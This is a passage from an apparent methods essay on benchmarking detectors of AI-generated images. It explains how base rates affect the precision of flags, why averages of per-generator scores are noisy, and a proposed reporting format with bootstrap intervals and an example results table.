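Suppose a platform receives 10,000 images, 1% of them fake, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 90 of the 100 fakes and flags 495 of the 9,900 photographs, so about 15% of the 585 flagged images are fake. On a benchmark with equal classes, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than raising recall. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 65% of flagged images would be synthetic. At the original rate of 5%, only 17% would be, even with perfect recall.

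Pangram's test produced no false alarms on 100 photographs, which is compatible with a false positive rate of either 0.1% or 3%. If 1% of images were fake and recall were near perfect, 91% of flags would be correct at the lower rate and 25% at the higher.

Benchmark builders cannot know the share of fakes that each user will meet, and a benchmark with 1% fakes would waste most of its budget on photographs. If they publish recall and the false positive rate separately, users can put their own π into the formula, which they cannot do with balanced accuracy alone. NPR and DDA have nearly the same average on DailyBench, but at 1% fakes only about 1.9% of NPR's flags and 3.4% of DDA's would be correct. Both figures are far too low for automatic decisions. If a person reviewed the flags instead, NPR would send them nearly three times as many real photographs as DDA.

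### Why keep an average at all?

A single average makes it possible to rank detectors, and a person choosing between 17 of them cannot weigh 119 separate results by eye. Averaging also reduces noise. With a few hundred images from a service, a detector's score on that service can be off by six points in either direction, so some differences between individual scores will come from chance. Gushchin and colleagues left the closed services out of part of their analysis for this reason.

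A detector's score on its worst generator is especially noisy. Suppose a detector truly catches 90% of fakes from each of 12 generators, and the test has 100 fakes from each. The lowest of the 12 observed scores will be about 85% on average, although no generator is harder than any other. With 1,000 fakes from each, it will be about 88.5%. Adding generators to a benchmark can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged, so detectors tested on more generators are at a disadvantage, and worst scores can't be meaningfully compared between benchmarks with different numbers of generators.

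Defining the average in advance also stops researchers from promoting whichever column their own detector wins, and a long table gives them many columns to choose from.

These arguments support publishing an average, but not on its own. The noise in small cells is a reason to print uncertainty intervals beside their results. A sensible compromise is to fix one average and its weights before testing, rank the detectors by it, and print the full results underneath.

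### A reporting format

The headline could be the family-macro average of fake recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, since that rate is closer to a user's decision than the default threshold. Each detector's entry would also include:

- the false positive rate for each source of photographs, with the number of photographs and an interval;
- the fake recall and ROC-AUC for every generator, with the number of fakes and an interval;
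- the generator-macro average and the worst-generator score;
- the threshold and the images used to set it, plus the recall and false positive rate at the detector's default threshold;
- recall on fake-only sets, in a separate table that does not enter any average.

When several fakes come from one photograph, the confidence intervals should account for that, which is easy to do with the bootstrap. The researcher draws photographs at random with replacement, includes all the fakes made from each, and recomputes every score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of each score's values forms its interval. To compare two detectors, the researcher records the difference between their scores in each repetition, which accounts for both having judged the same images.

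The table shows what part of such an entry would look like for PROBE, a detector that averaged 70.60% in DailyBench. The rates use the default threshold of 0.5, and the Wilson intervals treat the images as independent.

| Generator | Fakes | Fakes caught | 95% interval | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 19,398 | 96.65% | 96.4–96.9% | 12.3% |
| FLUX.1 | 20,328 | 19.18% | 18.6–19.7% | 12.2% |
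| FLUX.2 | 12,456 | 28.66% | 27.9–29.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 20,272 | 77.43% | 76.8–78.0% | 11.9% |
| Z-Image | 19,321 | 71.62% | 71.0–72.3% | 12.4% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 245 | 42.45% | 36.4–48.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-Image 2 | 274 | 36.13% | 30.7–42.0% | 13.1% |

PROBE's pooled recall is 60.6%, its generator-macro average is 53.2% and its family-macro average is 45.8%. Its lowest recall is 19.2%, on FLUX.1. The false positive rate hardly varies between rows, as expected when all the photographs come from the same collection, so a single figure of about 12% would be enough. The intervals for the two closed services overlap, so the test does not show which is harder for PROBE. The difference in its recall between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 is far too large to be due to chance.

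An operator can also weight the rows to match the mix of fakes on its platform. If half of the fakes came from GPT-Image 2, 30% from Nano Banana 2 and 20% from FLUX.2, PROBE would catch about 36.5% of them. If 1% of all images were fake and the false positive rate were 12%, about 3% of the images PROBE flagged would be fake.
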